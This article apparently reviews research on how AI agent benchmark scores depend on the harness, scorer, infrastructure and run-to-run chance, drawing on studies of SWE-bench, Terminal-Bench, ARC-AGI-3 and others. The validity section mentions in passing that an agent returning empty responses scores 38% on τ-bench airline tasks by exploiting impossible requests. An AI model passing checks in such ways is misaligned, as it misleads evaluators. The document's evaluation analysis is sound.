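# Validity and harness dependence of AI agent benchmark metrics

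## What is an agent benchmark score made of?

An AI agent is a language model running inside software, called a harness (or, in many papers, a scaffold), that lets it act. The harness gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and determines when the run ends. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks plus a procedure for marking them, and its main score is normally the share of tasks the agent solved. Companies quote these scores when they release models, researchers use them to argue that a new method works, and engineers use them to decide what to deploy. They all assume that the score reflects something stable about the model or the method. Whether it does depends on how the score was produced, so it helps to follow a single task from start to finish.

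### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks drawn from real Python projects. SWE-bench, the project behind it, builds each task from a past code change that resolved a reported issue and also touched the test files, and restores the code as it stood before that change. Some tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and these "fail-to-pass" tests are later used to grade the agent's work.

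Django, a framework for building websites, has a Paginator class that splits a long list into pages. In the task django-9296, an agent must add a way to loop over a Paginator object directly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave this task twice to Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, inside nano-agent, their own minimal harness. One run failed and the other succeeded, although their settings were identical.

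The first component is the environment. The agent works in a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer with the old code and its dependencies installed, and the evaluator chooses what else to include. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the model developers, documents its set-up in detail on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It cuts off the network and deletes all repository history after the date of the issue, because that history contains the human fix. If an evaluator leaves the history in place, the score depends partly on whether the agent thinks to look there.

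Next the harness builds the context, which is the text the model receives, from general instructions, the issue and a description of the tools. Epoch's prompt also includes a token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and an instruction not to modify the tests. That instruction matters because the scorer runs the repository's own tests, so a model that renames a method while restructuring the code can fail even if its solution is good.

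Then the model starts calling tools. Both Django runs used temperature 0, which in theory removes randomness from the model's choice of words, and in both Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one run went on to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". In the first run, the model then searched inside one file whose path it had assumed, and in the second it searched the whole directory. The evaluator chooses which tools to offer and in what form. Epoch supplies a command line, a file editor and a patch tool. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), Terminus 2, the reference harness for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, instead requires a structured reply with separate fields for analysis, plan, commands and completion.

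A model that handles such a format badly will sometimes send back a malformed reply, and the harness may ask again, ignore it or end the run. The company serving the model can also cause errors by rejecting a request or returning an empty answer. In a comparison of such providers, Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong, so provider errors lowered the score just as the model's own mistakes did. For its public results, Epoch AI clears the errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases.

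The stopping rule is another choice. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the evaluation software Inspect, lists caps on time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. A run that hits a cap still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". Epoch allows 2 million fresh tokens and 20 million cached ones, and a model that exceeds either limit must submit its files as they stand. Epoch rarely sees a model reach these limits. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending a web application, allows only 20 turns per request, and a cap that low is more likely to decide the outcome.

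The agent submits a patch, which is the difference between the old files and the new ones. Its closing message doesn't count toward the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point with the example of a flight-booking agent that says "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The harness may also affect which patch is submitted. According to SWE-bench, its full leaderboard includes systems that generate several candidate solutions and review them before submitting.

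The scorer is the procedure that turns the agent's output into a number. For SWE-bench, it applies the patch and runs the tests. In the first Django run, the agent found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke Python's syntax, so the tests failed. In the second run, the agent found the right place and the tests passed. Other benchmarks compare the output with a stored answer, or use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether the output is correct. Scoring also requires a rule for runs where the scorer produces no result. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* keeps crashes and likely infrastructure failures in the total, so a run in which the browser never started counts the same as a wrong patch.

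The final step is to average over tasks, and the number of tasks included varies. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks because 16 do not run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. This particular choice makes little difference. Epoch calculates that dropping its 16 tasks would lower GPT-5 Mini's result on another SWE-bench leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### A score has three arguments

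Here, a system means one particular model running in one particular harness. S(m, h, j) is the score of model m in harness h under scorer j, on a given set of tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation, B(M, H), without the scorer. S includes the scorer because the same finished files can pass one test suite and fail a stricter one.

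Engineers use "harness" both for the software around the model and for the infrastructure that runs a whole evaluation, hands out tasks and collects results. Anthropic calls the first the agent harness and the second the evaluation harness. Here "harness" always means the agent harness, denoted h.

A leaderboard normally lists one score per model. At best, it holds the other two arguments fixed, so each score is S(m, h₀, j₀) for the same harness h₀ and scorer j₀. Readers then take the scores as a ranking of the models, which assumes that the order would stay the same under another reasonable harness or scorer. The leaderboard doesn't test that assumption, and it isn't a safe one. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which changes to the harness alone moved one model from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.

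Often the harness h is not fixed. SWE-bench's full leaderboard accepts any system, so two neighbouring rows can differ in both model and harness. The project's developers originally wanted to evaluate language models, and they later added a separate leaderboard on which every model runs in the same bare-bones harness, mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, lists the harness in its own column. On its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of 1 September 2026, since archived, Claude Opus 5 was first with 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 second with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 96.2%, all in mini-SWE-agent. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so first and second place were three tasks apart, and second and third were one task apart.

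Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same number in three ways: as a property of the model when they compare papers, as a measure of the field's progress, and as a property of the agent when they decide what to deploy. They argue that only the last is well defined. This seems right for the number itself, because someone about to deploy m in h wants to know S(m, h, j), and for that purpose it doesn't matter which part is responsible for the score.

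### One attempt or several

The usual statistic is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. A related one, pass@k, is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers estimate both from repeated runs. If an agent solves a task in c out of r runs, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(r − c, k) / C(r, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging over tasks gives pass@k. Take a task that an agent solves in 4 of 10 runs. It contributes 0.40 to pass@1 and 1 − 15/45, or about 0.67, to pass@2. The stricter statistic pass^k asks that all k attempts succeed, and here pass^2 is 6/45, about 0.13.

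Pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 can differ widely for the same system. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, in a harness called R2E-Gym. Its pass@1 was 34.4%, its pass@5 52.9% and its pass^5 15.5%. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can check five candidate patches, while pass^5 matters to a company whose agent talks to customers unsupervised. Readers can learn very little about which system is better by comparing a pass@5 from one paper with a pass@1 from another.

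### Validity and reliability

A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits this into two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when the scorer reports success if and only if the agent solved the task.

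Reliability is the degree to which scores or rankings would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement under other acceptable conditions. A score can be reliable without being valid. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes some impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes these requests and scores 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o. The empty agent would presumably score 38% every time, but that score doesn't measure how well it understands ticketing rules.

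That definition depends on which conditions count as acceptable, and the researcher has to specify them. The idea comes from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics that asks, in the words of *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), how far a score generalizes to conditions "the researcher considers equally acceptable". *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies this to agents, noting that a system can give steady results within one harness while its rank among rivals depends heavily on that harness. A good fit between model and harness is part of what someone choosing a product needs to measure, but it is a source of error when ranking the models themselves.

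### Reruns and replications

A rerun repeats an evaluation with the original code and settings. When the SWE-bench team published results for GPT-5 and its smaller versions, it included the command and noted that anyone could reproduce the numbers with GPT-5-mini for $18. Running that command tests whether the published procedure yields the published number.

A replication tests the same claim independently, with a new implementation, new tasks or new conditions. The clearest example comes from GPQA-Diamond, which is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions rather than an agent benchmark. Epoch AI found that the popular evaluation libraries each use their own prompt wording and often a different default temperature. The scores that developers report still match those from independent runs. This is much better evidence than a rerun would give, because the scores agreed even though nobody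 had coordinated those choices. An agent benchmark has many more such choices, as the Django task showed, and a result can come out the same in every rerun and still depend on one of them.

### The arithmetic of chance

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. Suppose an agent solves 70% of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of similar tasks, which is what most readers have in mind when they take a score as a measure of skill. For pass/fail tasks the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the true average over that population, is then

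√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 89) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 60% to 80%. With 500 tasks the standard error would be 2.0 points.

Someone who runs the agent again on the same 89 tasks will usually see less movement than this. The reason is that 4.9 points covers two kinds of luck: which tasks ended up in the benchmark, and how the agent happened to do on each. Miller writes the variance of the score as

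(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where x is the agent's true success rate on a task and σ² is the variance of its result on that task from run to run. Rerunning fixed tasks exposes only the second term. Imagine that the agent always solves 50 of the 89 tasks, never solves 14, and has an even chance on the other 25. Its expected score is 70%. Only the 25 uncertain tasks can change between runs, and they shift the total by about 2.5 tasks, or 2.8 points. If no task were uncertain, every rerun would give the identical score, and the uncertainty about the wider population would remain. The two errors coincide only if the agent has the same chance on every task.

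Real agents fall in between. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times on 32 cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and varied on the remaining 16. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the model Devstral-2 in nano-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It averaged 63.5%, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points. The sampling formula gives 2.2 points for the same score.

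Both errors are valid, but they apply to different targets. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement by the US standards agency of a 2026 guide to evaluation statistics, calls these targets "benchmark accuracy", which covers the fixed questions, and "generalized accuracy", which covers the larger population of similar questions. In its data, some pairs of models differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A paper is therefore mistaken if it uses the smaller error to support a conclusion about the larger population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises this habit of treating the spread across reruns as the only measure of noise. The current Terminal-Bench leaderboard requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), and five trials on each of 89 tasks give 445 results. Putting n = 445 into the formula would give a standard error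 of 2.2 points, which is too small because the results still cover only 89 tasks. In the imagined example above, no number of reruns would bring the error for the wider population below about 4.0 points.

Repeated runs are worthwhile for finding out which of two systems is better. Tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so if both attempt the same tasks, much of the luck in task selection cancels out of the difference between their scores. Run-to-run luck doesn't cancel, and Wang found that it is usually the larger source of noise in such paired comparisons. Setting the temperature to 0 won't remove it. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, ran one model twice at that setting, and 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each system,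 and a 1-point improvement about 36. They note that most papers report only one run.

### Gains, error rates and recovery rates

Three further metrics build on scores like these, and each contains a comparison.

A self-improvement gain is the rise in an agent's score after the agent or another model revises the agent's harness, memory or weights. If only the harness changes, the gain is S(m, h′, j) − S(m, h, j), and it should be measured on tasks that were not used in the revision. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for instance, splits Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks into 36 for the search and 53 held out. At a 70% success rate, a score on 53 tasks has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points.

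A memory error rate is the share of an agent's stored facts, retrievals or answers that are wrong when checked against a record of what was right.

A recovery rate is the number of failures an agent recovers from during a task, divided by the total number of failures counted.

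## How much does a score move when only the harness changes?

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, using a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the benchmark's standard harness. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark.

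ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller breakdown for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, and the runs cost $26,098 and $18,817 respectively. Standard harness scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort setting, while adapter scores never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none".

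Players work out the rules of these games by trial and error over many turns. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to rebuild that understanding from its notes, which probably explains most of the gap.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the most widely quoted comparison mixed the two harnesses. It set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so about 37 of the 92 points came from the change of harness. The other 55 points came from the model, which is still a very large improvement.

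Gaps as large as 37 points are unusual. Most comparisons that hold the model and tasks fixed find a gap of 0 to 15 points, and its size depends on both the harnesses and how the comparison was made.

### Comparisons assembled from published scores

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, in the standardised harness SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. Zhang and colleagues took both scores from a public leaderboard run by the company Morph. They also list scores for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified of 58.6% in the open-source harness SWE-agent and 72–75% in the harness of Grok's developer, xAI.

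Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are the largest gaps it found, and a typical pair of harnesses would differ by less. Epoch AI concludes that the harness affects the overall score more than any other choice in the set-up, especially for weaker models.

The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models through shared harnesses on nine existing benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, HAL includes both SWE-agent, which was designed for repairing code repositories, and its own general-purpose harness, HAL Generalist. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL Generalist. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. A 34-point gap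 on this subset is 17 tasks, far more than chance would produce. HAL is closer to an experiment than the other examples because one project ran both harnesses. However, this comparison tests a specialist harness against a general-purpose one on the specialist's own kind of task, and few people would face that choice in practice.

A more general weakness of leaderboard comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that different teams built the harnesses with different engineering budgets, and the harnesses differ in many ways at once. The connection to the benchmark can also matter as much as the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a benchmark called Claw-SWE-bench, on which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Someone who saw only the first score would have blamed the harness for a bad connection. Selection also skews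 reported gaps upward, since people have more reason to write about a 15-point gap than a 1-point gap.

### Experiments with a fixed grid

Zhang and colleagues ran three models through three versions of a harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal version had no context compression, no retries and no checks on the model's work. The middle version compressed the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full version added self-checks at every step, loop detection and the ability to roll back to an earlier state. Between the minimal and full versions, GLM-5.1's score rose from 52.5% to 65.5%, GPT-5.4's from 55.0% to 63.5% and Kimi K2.6's from 52.0% to 60.5%. Because the minimal version was deliberately bare, these gains of 8.5 to 13 points reflect the combined effect of the added features rather than the gap between two finished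 products.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses as shipped, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode, with each of ten models on 274 workplace tasks. Each task has three to seven parts. An agent earns credit for each part it completes, but loses all credit if it breaks a safety rule, for example by disclosing sensitive data. For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

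Much of the spread comes from one harness, Nanobot, which finished last with six of the ten models. Without it, the gaps for the three GPT-5.6 models shrink from 5.0–6.6 points to 2.6–3.3. Chance also widens any gap between the best and worst of seven results. If an unchanged system had a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of seven runs would differ by about 4 points on average. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so their smaller gaps may be mostly noise, though the 39-point gap is clearly too large for that.

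*OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business operations, similarly runs each of ten models in five harnesses under two set-ups, labelled "full" and "search". That gives 20 groups in which only the harness changes. The gap between the best and worst harness in a group ranged from 3.5 to 15.4 points, with a median of 8.6.

### Small effects, and reruns as a yardstick

Other controlled comparisons have found little or no difference. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models through Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The differences between harnesses were 0 to 8 points, and even the 95% interval for the largest difference extends from 0 to 18 points. But 8 points is four tasks out of 50, and an experiment of this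 size would usually miss a real difference of 5 points.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied a different metric, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR normally uses two harnesses of its own. ReAct is a simple loop of action and result, while Triframe has the model propose several actions, rate them and execute only the best. Readers had suspected that these understate what models can do, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex. So METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. When it resampled the results, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

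METR also read the transcripts of runs in which the commercial harnesses did much worse, and corrected some scoring errors. It noticed that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do something, such as commit its changes, when there was no user to reply. Both products mostly serve people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run unattended. That may be why the extra engineering didn't help. The result is weaker evidence about GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that METR didn't test here and that may suit Codex better.

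Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness affects outcomes more than rerunning the same system. They ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 447 further tasks. For every model, they repeated at least part of the experiment with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome flipped was 13%, both when the harness changed and when the same system was rerun.

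On the larger set, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points, judging by their 90% intervals. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. A single run can be misleading. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference for that run alone. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

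Two exceptions were too large to dismiss. Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of the larger set in OpenCode, against 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, which put OpenCode about 14 points ahead on average. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. Changing the harness can therefore have a real effect on the score, but the size and direction of that effect depend on the model and the tasks.

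This result is consistent with the larger gaps because the studies made different comparisons. Liu and Han compared three mature products, all properly connected to the benchmark. HAL compared a specialist harness with a generalist one, and Zhang and colleagues removed features on purpose.

### Costs differ more than scores

Vats and Golev found that, with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens for each task solved, about 40 times as many as Goose's 28,000. The number of turns hardly differed, so nearly all of the gap comes from the tokens recorded per turn.

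The factor of 40 is probably too high. Vats and Golev relied on the token totals that each harness reported. For Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus, these come to fewer than 800 tokens per turn, which is very low for a harness that normally resends the instructions and the conversation each turn. In Harness-Bench, where Yao and colleagues counted all input and output tokens, including cached ones, Goose averaged 249,000 per task and OpenCode 331,000. Harness-Bench used other tasks and models, but a difference of a third is far smaller than a factor of 40. Vats and Golev themselves mention accounting differences as a possible contributor. Their confidence intervals don't rule this out, because they account for chance variation but not for counting errors.

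Harnesses still differed in cost when Liu and Han counted more carefully, pricing every run from its token counts. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Part of the difference comes from the instructions and tool definitions that a harness sends with every step, which total 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The harness that sends the fewest of these tokens isn't always the cheapest, though. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its history grew with each step. It used the most tokens of the three.

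Harnesses that cost more to run don't reliably produce better results. Yao and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw but fully completed 24.8% of the general tasks, compared with 31.0% for OpenClaw.

### What the model gets to see

The clearest evidence of how a harness affects scores concerns context management. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two configurations of the Yuj harness, both running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The control keeps the whole conversation in the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, and ends the run when the window is full. The treatment shortens old tool results once the window is half full. It leaves the newest four whole and keeps only the beginning and end of older ones, with a length limit that halves each time their age doubles. It also prompts the model to try something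 else when it repeats a failing command, and guards against a few predictable command problems.

| Benchmark | Context window (tokens) | Tasks | Solved by control | Solved by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 169 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43,008 | 169 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 262,144 | 169 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 | 316 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 262,144 | 316 | 101 | 99 |
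| FeatureBench | 47,104 | 183 | 2 | 3 |
| FeatureBench | 262,144 | 183 | 5 | 5 |

Trimming added 17 points on SWE-bench Verified when the context window was tight but made no difference when it was wide. Three other models also gained in the tight window, with Devstral rising from 22 solved tasks to 53. This makes sense because a long test log does harm only when it takes up space the model needs for something else.

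The tight-window gain comes partly from the stopping rule. The control stopped when it filled its window, while runs with trimming could continue, and they used 80.7 million prompt tokens against the control's 37.8 million. Lewis tested the changes only as a package, so nobody can separate the effect of the trimming from that of the warnings about repeated commands. Each configuration ran only once per task, and Lewis had set the trimming rule using earlier runs on the same benchmark families.

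Trimming can backfire when the harness replaces tool results with a notice before the model has seen them, which happened in 38 of the 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot that Yao and colleagues inspected. In one of these runs, the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and didn't start writing its solution until its 46th request.

Information can also be lost between the harness and the model, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI notes that many companies offer a copy of OpenAI's older request format that supports only some of their models' features. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between that format and its own. A harness that uses one common format for all models can therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

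### Tools, retries and limits

Qwen3.8-27B scores so poorly in Goose partly because of tool design. Goose offers a command line and a tool for reading images, but no tool for reading text files. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to nonexistent tools, 68 of them to a file-reading tool. Other models used the command line instead. In OpenCode, which has a file-reading tool, Qwen made no such mistakes. The missing tool can't explain the whole 39-point gap, since the bad calls occurred on only 33 of 261 tasks. In other Goose runs, Qwen worked out the right decisions but then kept reconsidering details without writing the required files.

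Stronger models seem to need less help from the harness. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. They report that *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that capable models do as well with a command line alone, and at lower cost. More tools can also hurt. Zhang and colleagues list a report by the software company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut the number of tools from 15 to 2. But they also list a case in which adding a search assistant called WarpGrep raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points.

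The gain from retries and checks also depends on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, moving from the minimal to the middle harness, a step that included retries, added 4.0 points for GLM-5.1, 3.5 for GPT-5.4 and 7.0 for Kimi K2.6. The next step, which included self-checks and rollback, added 9.0, 5.0 and 1.5 points, respectively. These figures are rough, since each cell had 100 tasks and two runs, which makes 1.5 points three successes out of 200.

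OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Verified probably comes from how it handles replies that are too long. Every harness limits the length of a single reply. When Claude Code cuts a reply off, it asks the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't, and 34 of its runs ended when a reply was cut off. Of those, 33 failed. Liu and Han then raised the limit on the 73 affected tasks and ran each twice. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

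Harnesses also differ in what they do when the model is stuck. Vats and Golev found that Goose mostly gave up without submitting a wrong answer. OpenHands-SDK more often ran out of turns or submitted solutions that failed the tests, and OpenCode ran out of time. These patterns were broadly similar with both models, which suggests they come from the harness. Part of the contrast comes from the set-up, though, because OpenCode had no cap on turns and the other two stopped at 40.

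A limit on context, time or tokens changes the score only if some of the attempts that hit it would otherwise have succeeded, and often they wouldn't have. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent overflowed the context window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks in a run, but the model also failed most of these tasks in the other two harnesses. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode more time on the same 45 tasks, every timeout disappeared and the number of successes changed by one. METR raised the token budget of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the measured time horizon barely changed.

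### Fit between a model and its own harness

Developers often train a model on records of work in a particular harness, so it might do best in that harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models' scores varied far less.

General-purpose models get only a small and inconsistent advantage from a harness associated with their own family. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested five model families, each in a harness associated with it and in Inspect, the UK AISI software, on 570 cases with three attempts each. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its own harness than in Inspect. GLM's scored 6.8 points lower in ZCode, which its developer advertises as 2.4 points better than Claude Code. For Claude, GPT and Qwen, the confidence intervals for the difference include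 or touch zero. Liu and Han likewise found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses on their larger set, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the hard tasks, Opus 5.5 had no lead in Claude Code.

The harness that suits a model best may also depend on the kind of work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. For Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek, each model's best harness changed from one benchmark to another. Only Kimi got its best score in the same harness, openJiuwen, on all three benchmarks.

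### Memory and processor limits

The computer running a benchmark can change the score even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's provider allowed short overruns.

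They then ran the benchmark with one Claude model under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap. The success rate was 6 points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01). Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate changed by no more than noise, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the extra memory began to allow different solutions.

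In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages, which works with plenty of memory but crashes under a strict memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library. Neither a strict limit nor a generous one is wrong, but they test somewhat different abilities, because a strict limit favours models that use little memory and a generous one favours models that rely on large packages.

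The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 tasks with ten attempts each, increasing memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and matched.

### Which tasks show large effects?

The harness seems to matter least when a capable model with a large context window repairs a code repository, provided the harness is competently built. Liu and Han also found no more than a 2-point difference between any two harnesses on 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, though they tested only one model there. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the larger SWE-bench set in all three harnesses, but scores that close to the ceiling leave little room for differences.

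Changing the harness moves scores more when the agent has to remember a lot, as on ARC-AGI-3 or in Lewis's tight windows. It also matters more when the harness has to supply an ability the task depends on. On the 26 Harness-Bench tasks with images and other non-text material, Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, but on the 274 general tasks its scores ranged only from 60.0 to 69.5. Weaker models also tend to be more sensitive to the harness. Across the ten models in Harness-Bench, those with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76).

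The scoring rule can magnify a small difference between harnesses. When Yao and colleagues counted only fully completed tasks, GLM-5.3 ranged from 22.3% in Codex to 35.8% in OpenCode, a gap of 13.5 points. With partial credit, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), agents build software projects from scratch and must pass every hidden test. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 17 projects in one harness and 12 in another, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 and 11. Each gap is almost 18 points, but that is only three projects and includes run-to-run variation. Across all the systems tested, 95 of the 121 failed submissions still passed at least 90% of the hidden tests.

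## Can a leaderboard rank models when each score also depends on a harness?

If a new harness added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same. A ranking changes only when a harness helps some models more than others, which statisticians call an interaction between model and harness. So harness gaps of 0 to 15 points don't by themselves show that leaderboards misrank models. Two papers from 2026 address the question directly. Zhang and colleagues compare how much scores vary across harnesses with how much they vary across models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Hardy, Azam and colleagues, estimates how well a ranking of models would hold up if the harness changed.

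### The Binding Constraint Thesis

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues argued that the harness often influences an agent's score more than the model does. For a given set of tasks, they define harness variance (HV) as the variance of one model's score across harnesses, and model variance (MV) as the variance of scores across models within one harness. Their Binding Constraint Thesis holds that HV is often at least as large as MV when the tasks are long and the models are frontier models of comparable ability. The thesis does not cover short tasks or comparisons in which one model is far ahead.

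Zhang and colleagues base their argument on control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. A model receives only the text that the harness gives it and retains nothing else between steps. The harness therefore influences whether a run keeps moving towards its goal, how fast relevant information drops out of the context, and how many steps pass before the model receives information about an error. They conclude that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but that the response to a mistake is a property of the harness. This conclusion is too strong because two models can respond quite differently to the same error message. The argument also provides no way to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from the model or from the harness.

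To measure this, they split the total variance of the scores into three parts:

total variance = model variance + harness variance + interaction variance.

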